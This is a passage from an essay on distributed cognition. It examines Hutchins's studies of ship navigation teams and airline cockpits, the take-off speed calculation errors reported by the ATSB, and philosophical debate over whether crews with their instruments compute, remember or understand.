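These groups are very simplified. The agents in Glinton's model have beliefs about only one fact, and the sailors above have only one opinion each. Real sailors can ask each other why they believe something, notice that two people are repeating the same report, or go and look again. Results about communication can also depend heavily on the numbers a modeller chooses. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor examined models in which communities of inquirers had seemed to do better with fewer connections, and found that this benefit did not hold up when they changed the parameters (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really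 More?*).

That is a good reason not to use Hutchins's result to advise teams to talk less. If the other two sailors had started at −0.3 instead of −0.1, talking would have brought all three round to the tank. But Hutchins claimed only that more communication is not *always* better, and one model in which it does harm is enough to show that this is possible. Finding out how often more communication does harm requires studies of real teams.

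### Do the members explain everything?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that the group did anything beyond what its members did. On the *Palau*, particular people asked for numbers, added them and passed them on. In the simulation, each network followed its own rules and responded to its own inputs. On this view, a full description of these steps would leave nothing for "the organisation" to have discovered or concluded.

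This is partly right, since no extra force acts on the team from above. But a description of every step has to include who received what from whom, which is a description of the organisation. Each sailor's first impression and rule for weighing opinions stay the same, yet the final result changes when the sailors talk from the start instead of staying silent. Studying each sailor separately, however carefully, would therefore not reveal which conclusion the group would reach.

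In the gyrocompass incident too, local adjustments may well explain how each part of the new arrangement came about, but that doesn't mean anybody had the whole arrangement in mind. Hutchins's point was that nobody did until it was already working. The phrase "discovered by the organization" suggests a second mind on the bridge. It would be less misleading to say that the team was using a good division of labour before anyone had recognised it, which still covers everything his evidence supports.

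As Blomberg points out in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Hutchins ascribes memory, perception and even confirmation bias to the system as a whole. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accept that such a system computes, but hold that cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains. Robert Rupert, also a philosopher, allows that the system may compute, but sees no explanatory benefit in calling it cognitive. Hutchins and his colleagues reply that a process counts as cognitive because of how its parts work together, whether those parts are in one brain or spread across several.

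The sociologist Graham Button doubted that even the computational language was useful. In a 1997 review of *Cognition in the Wild*, he praised the account of the navigators' work but argued that it would be just as convincing without any of the cognitive science. He added that sociologists had long been explaining how people coordinate their actions.

Button's test is a stronger objection to calling the team's work "cognitive" than to calling it "computation". Describing the gyrocompass incident as people helping each other under pressure is accurate, but it doesn't explain why splitting the work at the true heading saves four additions, or why one forgotten deviation then shifts all three lines. To explain these, one has to treat the team's work as a calculation and follow the numbers from one person to the next.

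## How does a cockpit remember its landing speeds?

Numbers are easier to follow through an airliner's cockpit than across a ship's bridge, because a cockpit has only two pilots. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins traced one small task on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. As the pilots slow down to land, they have to know how slowly they can safely fly at each stage, which depends on the aircraft's weight that day.

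### Why there is no single minimum speed

If an aircraft flies too slowly, its wing abruptly stops producing enough lift to hold it up. This is a stall. The aircraft loses height whatever its engines are doing, so a stall near the ground is very dangerous. The lift on a wing is:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and it has a maximum. In level flight the lift must equal the weight, so the slowest possible speed is:

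stall speed = √(2 × weight ÷ (air density × wing area × maximum lift coefficient))

A heavier aircraft therefore has to fly faster, and one with a larger or more curved wing can fly more slowly. Pilots change the wing in flight by extending slats from its front edge and flaps from its rear edge. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall. At 122,000 lb, the MD-80's minimum is 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted and 177 knots with the slats out. If the margin is proportionally the same in both cases, the slats let the wing produce about 64 per cent more lift at a given speed, since (227 ÷ 177)² is about 1.64.

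The pilots can't fully extend the flaps and slats early, because fast air puts a heavy load on them. The procedure in one operations manual is to wait until the plane is near the minimum speed for its current setting. The pilots also need a landing speed that is fast enough to keep control and climb away if the landing fails, but slow enough to stop on the runway.

### From a weight to a set of markers

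One pilot flies the aircraft while the other runs its systems, reads the checklists and talks to air traffic control. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when neither is very busy, the pilot who isn't flying prepares the landing speeds.

The fuel panel shows a gross weight of 121,600 lb. A booklet of speed cards has one card for every 2,000 lb or so. The second pilot turns to the nearest one, 122,000 lb, and props the booklet up where both pilots can see it. The card lists a minimum speed for each of six wing settings, from 227 knots down to 137, and two landing speeds, 132 knots with the flaps at 28° and 128 with the flaps at 40°. The weight and its speeds are on the same card, so a pilot who picks the right weight gets the right speeds without calculating anything.

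The second pilot then reads the speeds aloud and marks them on an airspeed dial by sliding four black pointers, called speed bugs, around its rim. The bugs mark 227 knots (slats and flaps retracted), 177 (slats out), 152 (slats out and flaps at 15°) and 128 (landing). The pilot flying repeats the numbers and sets four bugs on the other dial.

The same speeds now exist in several forms, which last for very different lengths of time:

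| Representation | Source | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of speed cards | Worked out and printed in advance | The aircraft's working life |
| Booklet open at 122,000 lb | Weight on the fuel panel | The rest of the flight |
| Spoken speeds | The open card | A moment |
| Speed bugs on two dials | The card, the spoken speeds or the other dial | This approach |
| The pilots' memories | Any of the above | Unknown |

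Copying the speeds creates chances for error. Hutchins notes that the most common mistake people make when reading from such cards is probably transposing digits. But the copies also make errors easy to find. If the pilot flying hears 177 and sets the bug to 171, it won't match the card, the other dial or what both pilots said aloud.

### Slowing down

At about 7,000 feet above the airfield, the crew starts to slow the aircraft. When the needle nears the bug at 227 knots, the pilot flying calls for "flaps 0", which means slats out and flaps still in. The other pilot can check that the speed is suitable, and moves the flap handle to the matching label. Some airlines also require both pilots to confirm from an indicator that the slats are out before the speed falls below 227 knots. The crew does much the same for later settings.

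At this point, the pilots have to remember that the space between the first two bugs means "slats out", and notice when the needle is about to enter it. Neither has to read 227 off the dial or even remember it, because they are judging whether the needle is close to a bug instead of comparing two numbers.

Hutchins thinks airlines probably had one pilot call for the flaps and the other move the handle so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls. This division of work also means that a second person looks at the speed before the wing changes shape.

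On the final approach, a checklist item requires each pilot to compare the bugs on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out the height, the speed relative to the target ("plus four" means four knots too fast) and the rate of descent. After the final flap setting, that pilot also speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target.

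### The orange marker

A fifth marker on each dial shows the target speed. Pilots call it the salmon bug because of its orange colour. Its base covers about ten knots of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. The pilot can see this without reading the exact speed and subtracting.

The designers did not intend pilots to use the base this way. The engineer who wrote the specification for the equivalent instrument on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the document did not even state the base's width. The engineers wanted the base to be easy to find but never hide more than one mark, so the drawings showed it just fitting between two large marks ten knots apart.

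Designers can remove a useful property like this without knowing it was there. In many later cockpits, a strip of numbers called a speed tape replaced the round dial. Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, points out that a tape gives the current speed accurately but looks much the same whether the aircraft is fast or slow, and usually doesn't show the whole range of safe speeds. Pilots could judge their speed on the old dial without looking straight at it. Many said they were uncomfortable with the tapes but struggled to explain why. To address this, Hutchins designed a prototype display that always shows the full range of safe speeds.

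### Whose memory is it?

Hutchins argues that speed bugs are part of how the cockpit remembers speeds. He rejects the usual description of them as a memory aid, and concludes that they "do not help pilots remember speeds". He says a system remembers when it creates a representation, keeps it, and later uses it to organise what happens. By this definition, a bug set at 177 knots half an hour before landing is a memory even if both pilots have forgotten the number.

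It is hard to dispute Hutchins's argument that a psychologist who knew everything about the two pilots' memories still could not explain how the slats extend at the right speed, because that also depends on the card, the bugs and the flap handle. But he also writes that adding the bugs does nothing to alter the pilots' memory, which is a stronger claim than his own account supports. Elsewhere in the paper he says that reading, speaking and setting the speeds may fix them more firmly in both pilots' minds, and that without more evidence nobody can know how well or for how long. The bugs make it less necessary for a pilot to remember the speeds, but Hutchins did not test whether the pilot remembers them better or worse.

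Hutchins calls the account "somewhat stylized". He took the procedure from a major airline's manual and drew on his own experience as a pilot, recordings of crews in simulators and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. He left out extended examples from those flights because he thought the technical detail would overwhelm readers who don't fly. He never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, though he adds that crews occasionally fail to, sometimes with fatal results. The paper is therefore good evidence of how the task normally works, but it can't show how often the cross-checks fail.

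### A missed radio call

In a companion study, *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), Hutchins and Tove Klausen analysed a video of what a crew of three airline pilots said and did in a realistic flight simulator. Hutchins lists the study in *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* among the publications of the same project. In the passage they examine, the first officer is flying and the captain is on the radio. The aircraft has permission to climb to 23,000 feet, and the captain asks the controller for a higher altitude.

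As the controller begins to answer, the first officer reaches for the altitude alert knob, evidently expecting to enter a new altitude. But the controller tells the crew to contact another controller on 132.8 megahertz, and the first officer pulls their hand back. The captain should acknowledge the instruction but doesn't. The first officer looks at the captain and says "thirty-two eight". The captain repeats this as a question, the first officer confirms it, and the captain tunes the radio.

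The frequency passed from the controller's voice to the first officer's memory, then back into speech, and then onto the radio dial. Handling the radio was the captain's job, so the crew could recover the number only because the first officer had been listening too. Hutchins recommends that both pilots listen whenever possible, so that the crew has a shared memory of its instructions. He also explains that when one pilot fails to answer a controller, the other notices the silence and finds it meaningful because both know that an answer is due, and each knows that the other knows it.

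This is one exchange in a simulator, and the researchers had to infer from a hand movement what the first officer expected. Still, the recovery worked because the first officer had heard the controller directly, so the captain's lapse could not affect what the first officer remembered. This matters for the speed bugs too.

### When all the copies agree

If the second pilot misreads 122 as 112 and opens the booklet at 112,000 lb, the speeds on that card should be about 4 per cent too low, because stall speed varies with the square root of weight. The first bug would then be nine or ten knots too low, and the landing speed would be about 123 knots instead of 128.

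The pilot flying repeats the speeds correctly, both dials match each other and the card, and the crew finds nothing wrong on the final checklist. The airspeed needle is on the salmon bug, but the aircraft is approaching the runway five knots too slow. The checks miss the error because they all compare numbers that came from the same wrong card.

Comparing the weight on the card with the 121,600 lb shown on the fuel panel, a few inches above, would easily reveal the mistake. But this check would miss an error in the gross weight itself, which is the sum of the fuel on board and the weight of everything else. If somebody got the second figure wrong before departure, the card and the panel will match, but the weight will be wrong.

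In the later paper, Hutchins says that detecting an error generally requires comparing representations of the same thing "developed from different sources or via different processes". He doesn't always apply this condition strictly. In the late 1980s, a major airline had one pilot set each new target altitude, announce it and point to the display until the other pilot had read it aloud. Hutchins counts eight opportunities to detect an error in this procedure, against four in the standard one. But if only the first pilot heard the controller, and misheard, the second pilot's reading just confirms what the first pilot set. The extra opportunities help most when both pilots were listening to the controller.

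Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot enters the wrong weight on one flight in 1,000. Comparing copies of the resulting speeds, however many times, doesn't lower that rate. If a second pilot works out the speeds separately from the load sheet and makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, both will be wrong on only one flight in a million, and even then the crew will miss the error only if their mistakes match. But if the load sheet itself is wrong on one flight in 10,000, both pilots will use the same wrong figure and their speeds will agree. These undetected errors will be about a hundred times as common as flights on which both pilots make their own mistakes.

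### Errors in take-off speeds

Most of the evidence about such failures comes from take-off, when crews do a similar calculation. They need V1, the highest speed at which they can still abandon the take-off; VR, the speed at which they raise the nose; and V2, the minimum speed for climbing away if an engine fails. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found 31 accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009 in which crews had calculated or entered wrong figures (*Take-off performance calculation and entry errors*, 2011).

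In one case described by the Flight Safety Foundation, a dispatcher gave the take-off weight as 120,000 kg instead of 210,183 kg. The crew called V1 at 114 knots instead of 136 and raised the nose at 125 knots instead of 140, but they recovered. At Halifax in 2004, a Boeing 747 crew used speeds and thrust that a laptop had calculated from the previous flight's weight. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, was briefly airborne and hit an earth bank. At Melbourne in 2009, somebody entered a weight 100 tonnes too low for an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board, and its tail struck the ground. Australian Aviation quotes the official finding that the error was not detected in any of the later checks.

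One airline's procedure, described by the ATSB, shows how this can happen. The captain reads the weights from the load sheet, and the first officer writes them on a card, looks up the speeds and adds them. The captain checks the card and types the speeds into the flight computer, which displays them on both pilots' screens, and the crew then confirms that both screens are correct. By this stage both pilots have checked the speeds, and the card, computer and screens all match, but every speed may be based on the same misread weight. Some airlines required crews to cross-check the speeds but not the weight.

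Before an accident at Auckland in 2003, a Boeing 747 crew replaced the flight computer's take-off speeds with speeds they had worked out from the airline's charts using the wrong weight. The two methods generally agree to within three knots, but the computer had no function to warn the crew that the speeds differed. New Zealand's investigators asked Boeing to add one. Boeing replied that it would miss many errors, because crews may also enter the wrong weight in the computer, and that it would give false alarms, because the charts take account of more conditions. Both objections are reasonable criticisms of how well the second calculation would work as a check, but they don't show that crews are better off without one.

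Other arrangements keep the two calculations further apart. In a procedure described in slides hosted by NASA, the crew enters the take-off weight in a portable computer but enters the weight without fuel in the aircraft's own system, which then adds the fuel. Each produces a set of speeds, and a typing mistake in one won't appear in the other. At Copenhagen in 1999, a crew entered the weight without fuel as the take-off weight. After that incident, the airline added a warning for any weight more than 8,000 kg from the average for that route. The average comes from earlier flights, so a mistake on the current flight can't affect it.

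The ATSB cites a study of 102 flights (Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson, 2004) in which captains caught 38.4 per cent of first officers' errors, while first officers caught only 14.9 per cent of captains'. On the navigation bridge, too, the senior person had usually done the junior person's job. A procedure that relies on the first officer to check the captain may therefore give less protection than one that relies on the captain to check the first officer.

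None of this gives a failure rate. The ATSB assumes that crews make such errors often and usually catch them before take-off, in which case nobody has to report them. Accident records contain the errors that weren't caught in time, whereas Seifert and Hutchins mostly saw errors that people caught.

### Why the errors are hard to see

In *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, Henriqson, van Winsen, Saurin and colleagues (2011) applied Hutchins's approach to these failures. They observed flights, interviewed people, studied documents and analysed 22 events. *Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), the doctoral thesis from the same research, sorts the failures into 12 types.

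The paper identifies four weaknesses in the interactions between people and devices. No representation in the cockpit is complete. Some steps require a person to interpret a number where the procedure assumes they will just pass it on. Crews don't always coordinate in the order the manual sets out. And the controls meant to prevent failures are accurate but inadequate. The typed speeds at Auckland are a good example of this last weakness, since a check that the screens match the card can work perfectly and still miss that the weight is wrong.

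*A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system* (Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues, 2019) takes the approach further by modelling the instruments of a DC-9 cockpit as agents alongside the pilots. Calling a dial an agent does little to help explain a wrong speed, but a map of which steps depend on which others could help an airline find where one wrong number would affect everything else.

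The pilots' own sense of what is normal is the one source in the cockpit that doesn't depend on the load sheet. A 2008 French study by the Laboratory of Applied Anthropology, which the ATSB discusses, suggested that pilots should be able to work out roughly that a 747 weighing 190,000 kg empty, with 45,000 kg of load and 115,000 kg of fuel, must weigh about 350,000 kg. A pilot who knows this will question a figure of 250,000 kg. The study also raised the concern that figures may not stay in a pilot's mind long enough to build up this sense of scale. If so, the speed bugs have a drawback that Hutchins's account leaves out, because sparing pilots from remembering the speeds may also leave them less able to notice a wrong one.

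Experience can also mislead crews. Some crews in the ATSB's cases had moved to the Airbus A340 from the Boeing 767, whose take-off weight is close to the A340's weight without fuel. When they mistakenly used the A340's weight without fuel instead of its take-off weight, the figure looked familiar.

Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, found something similar in pilots' movements. They recorded pilots in simulators, asked some to think aloud, and reviewed the recordings with others afterwards. Much of flying consisted of practised sequences of movement, in which each action leads into the next. Pilots who flew more than one type of aircraft sometimes began a sequence from the other cockpit, and could miss a speed or an action tied to it. Roth and colleagues argue that both Hutchins and Henriqson's team had left out the role of these practised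 movements. A pilot who knows the correct procedure and has the correct speeds on the dial may still not look at them, because the sequence practised in the other aircraft doesn't include looking at that point.

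## What exactly does no member of the crew represent?

A pilot who doesn't look at the airspeed dial can fly too slowly even though a bug marks the right speed. At that moment the cockpit holds a number that neither pilot has in mind. People who write about the *Palau* often make a bigger claim, that its crew carried out a computation which no member represented. This could mean that nobody represented:

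- the answer, which is the ship's position
- the steps in between, such as each bearing and each pencil line
- the procedure as a whole, meaning who does what and in what order
- the reasons why the procedure gives the right position

The *Palau* is a good example of some of these and a bad example of others.

### The answer

Philosophers who cite the *Palau* often say that nobody aboard knows where the ship is. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, agreed that no one person could do all the work in the time available, but he thought that one person does learn the result. This is the navigator who combines the bearings on the chart, and perhaps an assistant. Others in the pilothouse know the position once somebody tells them. (Giere's "navigator" is doing the job that this account has called the plotter's.)

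Hutchins's own descriptions support Giere. The plotter sees the three lines cross, and then has to use the position, because the team must choose landmarks for the next fix. If a bearing to a landmark 4,000 yards away is wrong by one degree, its line moves sideways by about 70 yards. The fix also moves by about 70 yards if that line crosses another at a right angle, but by about 200 yards if they cross at only 20°. So someone has to anticipate where the ship will be and pick landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles.

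In Hutchins's video from a Navy ship, navigators sometimes choose landmarks together, tracing possible lines on the chart with their fingers before anyone draws them. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, also describes the plotter and the recorder on the *Palau* choosing landmarks together. At least two people at the chart table therefore have reason to think about the position, and the conning officer needs it to direct the ship.

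The bearing takers, by contrast, have to be able to find the next landmark, but they can do their job without being told where the last set of lines crossed. They have a good view of the harbour, so they know where the ship is in the way a ferry passenger might, but they may not know its position on the chart.

Even the plotter doesn't always know the ship's current position. If it takes half a minute to report and plot the bearings, a ship doing 10 knots has gone about 170 yards further by the time the plotter has drawn the lines. The plotter then knows where the ship was and has to estimate where it is now. And if two bearing takers make errors that happen to agree, the lines form a small triangle in the wrong place, and the plotter believes a false position. But when the bearings are good, it seems right to say that the plotter knows the position, even though this knowledge depends on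 other people's readings, because much of what anyone knows depends on other people.

### The steps in between

Nobody on the *Palau* followed every step as it happened. A bearing taker saw the water tower line up with the hairline in the sight but didn't see the line on the chart, and the plotter drew that line without having seen the tower in the sight.

Some information never reaches the chart table. As Toon explains, Hutchins described the log as a filter as well as a memory, because it passes on the bearings without the timing of the readings. If one bearing taker reads the scale ten seconds late, the log looks the same as if the reading had been on time. The plotter may work out that something is wrong, but not from the log alone.

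The crew could also delegate a task so completely that only one person was following it. Chief Richards once told another sailor, Smith, to watch the depth gauge and report when the water was less than 20 fathoms (120 feet) deep. Hutchins compared this to a daemon, a computer program that waits for some condition and then acts. Richards could then attend to other things, and Smith could do the job without knowing what anyone would do with the warning.

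No member of the crew represented all the steps, but this is a modest claim, because somebody was still aware of each reading and each line. One mind can handle the computation, since a single navigator does it alone on the open sea. Brown points out that on a large ship near land, the vantage points are too far apart for one person to do everything in time.

### The procedure as a whole

Usually someone in the crew does know the whole procedure. Senior members have done the junior jobs, and on ships that have an evaluator, the evaluator has to know the work well enough to judge it. Someone who has done every job may still not understand how the jobs fit together, but Seifert and Hutchins found people who understood enough to diagnose mistakes made several steps earlier.

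The gyrocompass failure may be an exception, if Hutchins is right that the crew used its new division of labour before anyone aboard had discovered it. But the period when nobody represented the new procedure was temporary, and it began only because the usual procedure had broken down.

### The reasons why it works

It is harder to say how many of the crew knew why their method worked. Hutchins described navigation using a distinction from David Marr, a vision scientist. Marr held that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, how it represents the information, and what physically carries out the work.

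At the top level, a line of position is a one-dimensional constraint, because the ship could be anywhere along it. A fix combines two such constraints to give a point on a two-dimensional surface. The middle level consists of compass degrees and the lines on the chart, and the bottom level consists of the sailors and their instruments.

Hutchins argued that traditional navigators in Micronesia compute the same thing in a very different way. They think of the canoe as stationary while the water moves past it, and they measure progress by the changing bearing of a reference island. Seeing birds can supply a constraint, because it indicates how far the canoe is from land. A navigator in either tradition could navigate safely for a lifetime without ever hearing of one-dimensional constraints.

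The plotter on the *Palau* had to understand a bearing as a direction in space, but could do the job without knowing why a gyrocompass settles on north or how the chart maker made a straight pencil line represent a line of sight on a round earth. Other people had worked these things out long before the voyage. In the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins calls the gradual build-up of structure in navigators' tools a cognitive process in its own right.

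Hutchins studied how the crew worked, which doesn't establish how much each sailor could have explained. Some of them probably understood much of the theory, but plausibly nobody aboard could have given all the reasons why every chart, instrument and rule of thumb was reliable. Of the four meanings, this one probably does hold on an ordinary day, and not knowing all those reasons is a more serious gap than not having seen every bearing.

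### Four claims about the system

None of this settles whether the crew and its instruments, taken together, can think. Blomberg separates four claims that Hutchins's readers often run together:

- **Ethnography:** cognitive scientists have a poor idea of what people use their minds for, and observing everyday work can improve it.
- **Computation:** a crew with its tools is a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as a unit.
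- **Extended cognition:** a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the body.
- **Agency:** a crew with its tools can have a form of agency, and can itself remember, perceive and reason.

Someone can accept the claim about ethnography without accepting the one about computation. Blomberg's example is a study of a London Underground control room by the sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff. The two staff members constantly paid some attention to each other, and did their own tasks in ways that let the other see what they were doing. Cognitive scientists might well want to know how people manage this, but Heath and Luff described it without treating the control room as a computer.

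Accepting that the crew computes doesn't commit anyone to extended cognition either. Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all allow that a crew may be a computational system of some sort, but they hold that cognition occurs only inside the individual.

Extended cognition doesn't by itself make the crew an agent either. One might say that the alidade's scale and hairline become part of how a bearing taker perceives the water tower. That would extend one sailor's mind to include the instrument, but it wouldn't give the crew a mind of its own.

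Blomberg thinks Hutchins's own criterion for drawing boundaries makes that last step difficult. Hutchins puts the edge of a cognitive system where the flow of information drops steeply. Each bearing that the bearing takers telephone to the chart table is one of 360 whole numbers, which is less than nine bits of information. Much more passes between the plotter's eyes, hands, hoey and chart. By this measure, the crew looks more like several systems with narrow links between them than like one system.

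A defender could measure integration differently. Andy Clark, for example, emphasises whether someone's skills have developed to rely on information being available outside the head. A crew that has trained together might be closely integrated in this sense, even if its members say little over the phone. Blomberg grants this possibility, but asks whether it matters if the crew as a whole has no experiences.

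He does think one of the claims relies on another. If the crew isn't an agent, he argues, it is hard to see why cognitive science, rather than sociology, should study it as a unit. Rupert's alternative is that thinking depends heavily on the thinker's surroundings but still takes place inside the thinker. This would give psychologists a reason to study the whole bridge, but only to understand the people on it. Blomberg sees no such difficulty if the aim is to understand a workplace and its technology. An investigator who wants to know why a fix was wrong can follow the bearings through the crew without first deciding whether the crew is an agent.

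### Can a logbook remember?

Hutchins meant the stronger claims literally. Toon quotes him as saying that using the language of computation to describe the navigation team is "not a metaphorical extension at all".

Hutchins's argument is partly historical. People were writing down symbols, storing them and changing them according to rules long before anyone had a computational theory of the mind. Cognitive scientists then used this activity as a metaphor for what happens in the head. On a ship's bridge, the description is literal, because sailors write symbols down, store them and work on them. Hutchins says cognitive science made a "category error" when it credited the abilities of a person working with tools and other people to whatever is inside the person.

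This works better for "computing" than for "remembering". Arithmetic on paper is an ordinary case of computation. But people ordinarily use "remember" for what people and animals do, so the history of computing gives little reason to apply it to a logbook. To apply it that way, Hutchins needs the broad definition from his cockpit study, which requires only that a representation be stored and later used. The bridge with its log meets this definition, but his critics can reply that the definition leaves out something essential to memory.

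Rupert objects that a group can be a cognitive system only if its representations are mental. The digits 045 in the log are a conventional sign. They stand for a direction because sailors have learned to read them that way, and they affect what happens by prompting thoughts in whoever reads them. Rupert argues that signs like these do not qualify under several well-known theories of mental representation. Blomberg thinks this objection is correct but limited.

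Calling the crew's work a computation doesn't answer him. Toon cites the philosopher Tim Crane, who observed that a computation is a systematic relation among representations. Calling something a computation therefore assumes that its parts stand for things, but doesn't explain why they do.

The best reply is that the same digits can have two roles. To the recorder, 045 is a number to write down. In the crew's work, it connects a landmark on the shore with a line on the chart, and this connection can be described without mentioning what the recorder thinks. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might count as an agent if it computed with representations that no member could read as such. That would give Rupert's opponents an example of something in the group that isn't just a sign for its members. But an ordinary fix doesn't seem to contain one, because someone on the bridge reads each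 bearing and line.

### Computing, thinking and knowing

Adams and Aizawa prefer to call the crew's work "naturally occurring computation". They say that processes with the distinguishing features of cognition have so far been found only in brains, though they don't claim that cognition outside the brain is impossible.

The usual answer is Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, according to which we should call a process outside the head cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive inside the head. We call it thinking when a navigator adds the deviation to the compass heading mentally, so by this principle we should also call it thinking when two sailors do the sum on paper. Adams and Aizawa can reply that mental arithmetic has features the sum on paper lacks, and the principle doesn't specify which features matter.

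Brown, who is sympathetic to Hutchins, also denies that cognition and computation are the same. Human cognition at its best is flexible, creative and serves many purposes, while taking an ordinary fix is close to a set routine. The crew's recovery from the gyrocompass failure supports Hutchins better, since the crew adapted to something new. Adams and Aizawa could still say that the flexibility belonged to the individual sailors.

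Giere takes a middle position. He calls the crew and its instruments a cognitive system because they reliably produce knowledge of where the ship is, but he limits what counts as part of that system. A device belongs if it affects the particular result, but not if it merely keeps the system running. The gyrocompass is therefore part of the system, while the generator that powers it isn't.

But Giere doesn't think that the system knows anything. His clearest example is Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of physics experiments at CERN, which can involve hundreds of people over several years. Because no individual could produce the results, she treated the experiment as the knower. Giere thought this was unnecessary, because we can say that the experiments have established something and that the people involved can then come to know it in the ordinary way. He took the same view of the Hubble Space Telescope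 in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), arguing that cognitive science needs no idea of distributed knowledge beyond what people know collectively.

A bug on the airspeed dial may seem like a counterexample. If both pilots have forgotten the figure of 227 knots, the bug still leads them to extend the slats at the right time, so something in the cockpit is doing what knowledge of the speed would do. Giere could answer that the bug is a record, and that the pilots know what they need to when they look at it. I think this is right about cockpits and ships, but it requires someone to look at the record.

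Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, objects that Giere's version still has all the features of the individual cognition it was meant to replace. In his reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere accepts part of this description. He rejects the parity principle and says that scientific cognition is centred on people even though it extends beyond them. His position is consistent and suits the *Palau*, where people set the task and use the answer.

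Giere also doubted there was yet a fact about whether minds extend beyond people. He expected scientists to settle the question, if they ever did, through many separate decisions about how best to develop a science of cognition. Hutchins later took a similar view, describing distributed cognition as a way of looking at things. If they are right, two people could agree about everything that happened on the bridge and still disagree about whether to call it cognition.

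Button would rather not use the word "represent". In his *Book Review* of *Cognition in the Wild*, he argues that cognitive scientists are wrong to treat the mind as a computer, and that Hutchins extends their mistake to society. He points instead to sociologists such as Talcott Parsons, who thought that people coordinate by following shared norms about each other's roles, and Harold Garfinkel, who thought that they act in ways others can observe and make sense of. A recorder who repeats each bearing aloud fits Garfinkel's theory well.

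But Hutchins doesn't need the theory of mind that Button rejects. In his book's introduction, he makes no special commitment about the kind of computation that goes on inside individuals. Even if brains are nothing like computers, sailors who add a heading to a relative bearing are doing a sum. Button's objection has more force against words such as "perceive" and "remember", if those words add nothing to a description of who read, wrote and said what.

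### What all sides can accept

All of these writers could accept a weaker claim. The crew found the ship's position by dividing the work among its members and their instruments, and no one carried out or followed every step as it happened. To explain why a particular fix was right or wrong, one has to trace what passed from each person or instrument to the next.

Adams, Aizawa and Rupert can agree with the claim because it leaves cognition in the head. Giere can agree because it allows that the plotter knows the answer, and Button because it describes a division of labour without calling it a computation. Hutchins believed it too, along with a good deal more. The claim could be true even if the crew as a group has no mind and someone aboard understood the whole procedure.

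## Is computing an answer the same as understanding the system?

A crew could find its position even if nobody aboard understood the procedure. As an extreme case, suppose four sailors have each learned one job by rote. Two take bearings by matching landmarks to photographs, one keeps the log, and one plots the lines by copying a diagram. In the earlier example with the lighthouse, water tower and chimney, they would mark the correct position, (0, 0), but none of them could explain why it was correct.

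### What understanding lets people do

You can know that it is raining just by opening your eyes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more than this, and many philosophers describe it by what it enables people to do. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

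The philosopher Alison Hills holds that someone who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over it and the reasons for it. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) lists the six abilities Hills has in mind, though a person may not need all of them. The person can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and supply the right reasons when given the conclusion. They can also do the last two in similar cases. Being told the reason isn't enough. A sailor who hears that a fix was wrong because somebody misread the tower's bearing can repeat this without knowing which way the error moved the line of position.

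The abilities Hills lists suggest two practical tests for people who operate a system. One is whether they can explain why it did what it did, and the other is whether they can say what it would do if some part of it changed. A third test, which isn't on Hills's list but matters just as much for safety, is whether they can recognise a case outside what they know.

Asking people whether they understand would be easier, but their answers are unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. Some philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa, doubt that understanding involves any special abilities beyond those of ordinary knowledge, but the three tests are useful even if Khalifa is right.

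### A good fix in the wrong place

The sailors who learned by rote fail all three tests. The plotter can explain why the ship is at (0, 0) only by saying that the lines cross there. None of the sailors can say how a gyrocompass error would affect the fix, or recognise when their usual check has stopped working.

Suppose the water tower stands at (4000, 4000) instead of (3000, 3000), so that its true bearing is still 045°, and a faulty gyrocompass makes every bearing 2° too high. The bearing takers report 002°, 047° and 092°. The three lines cross at a single point, normally the best sign of a good fix, but the point is about 197 yards north-west of the ship.

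This happens because the ship and the three landmarks now lie on one circle. The fault turns each line by 2° about its landmark, so the turned lines all meet at another point on the same circle. With the tower in its original place, the same fault would have left a triangle with short sides of about 70 yards. The rote crew would trust the fix, but a navigator who understands why the triangle works as a check can see that it won't reveal this kind of error here, and choose a different landmark.

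Machine learning systems can also give right answers for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes how a neural network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information accidentally included in the images. The network can be highly accurate on those images, so checking only its answers on them won't reveal the problem.

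### What a group knows before anyone has worked it out

Perhaps the crew understands more as a group than any of its members does. Logicians have an exact definition of what the members' knowledge adds up to, which they call distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses used it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* to analyse networks of computers that each have only some of the information.

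A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation that remains possible once the members' information is combined. Each member has an accessibility relation, which links the actual situation to all the situations that this member cannot rule out. The group's relation is the intersection of these, as *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) explains, so one member who can rule out a situation rules it out for the whole group. For a group G, a fact *p* and an actual situation *w*:

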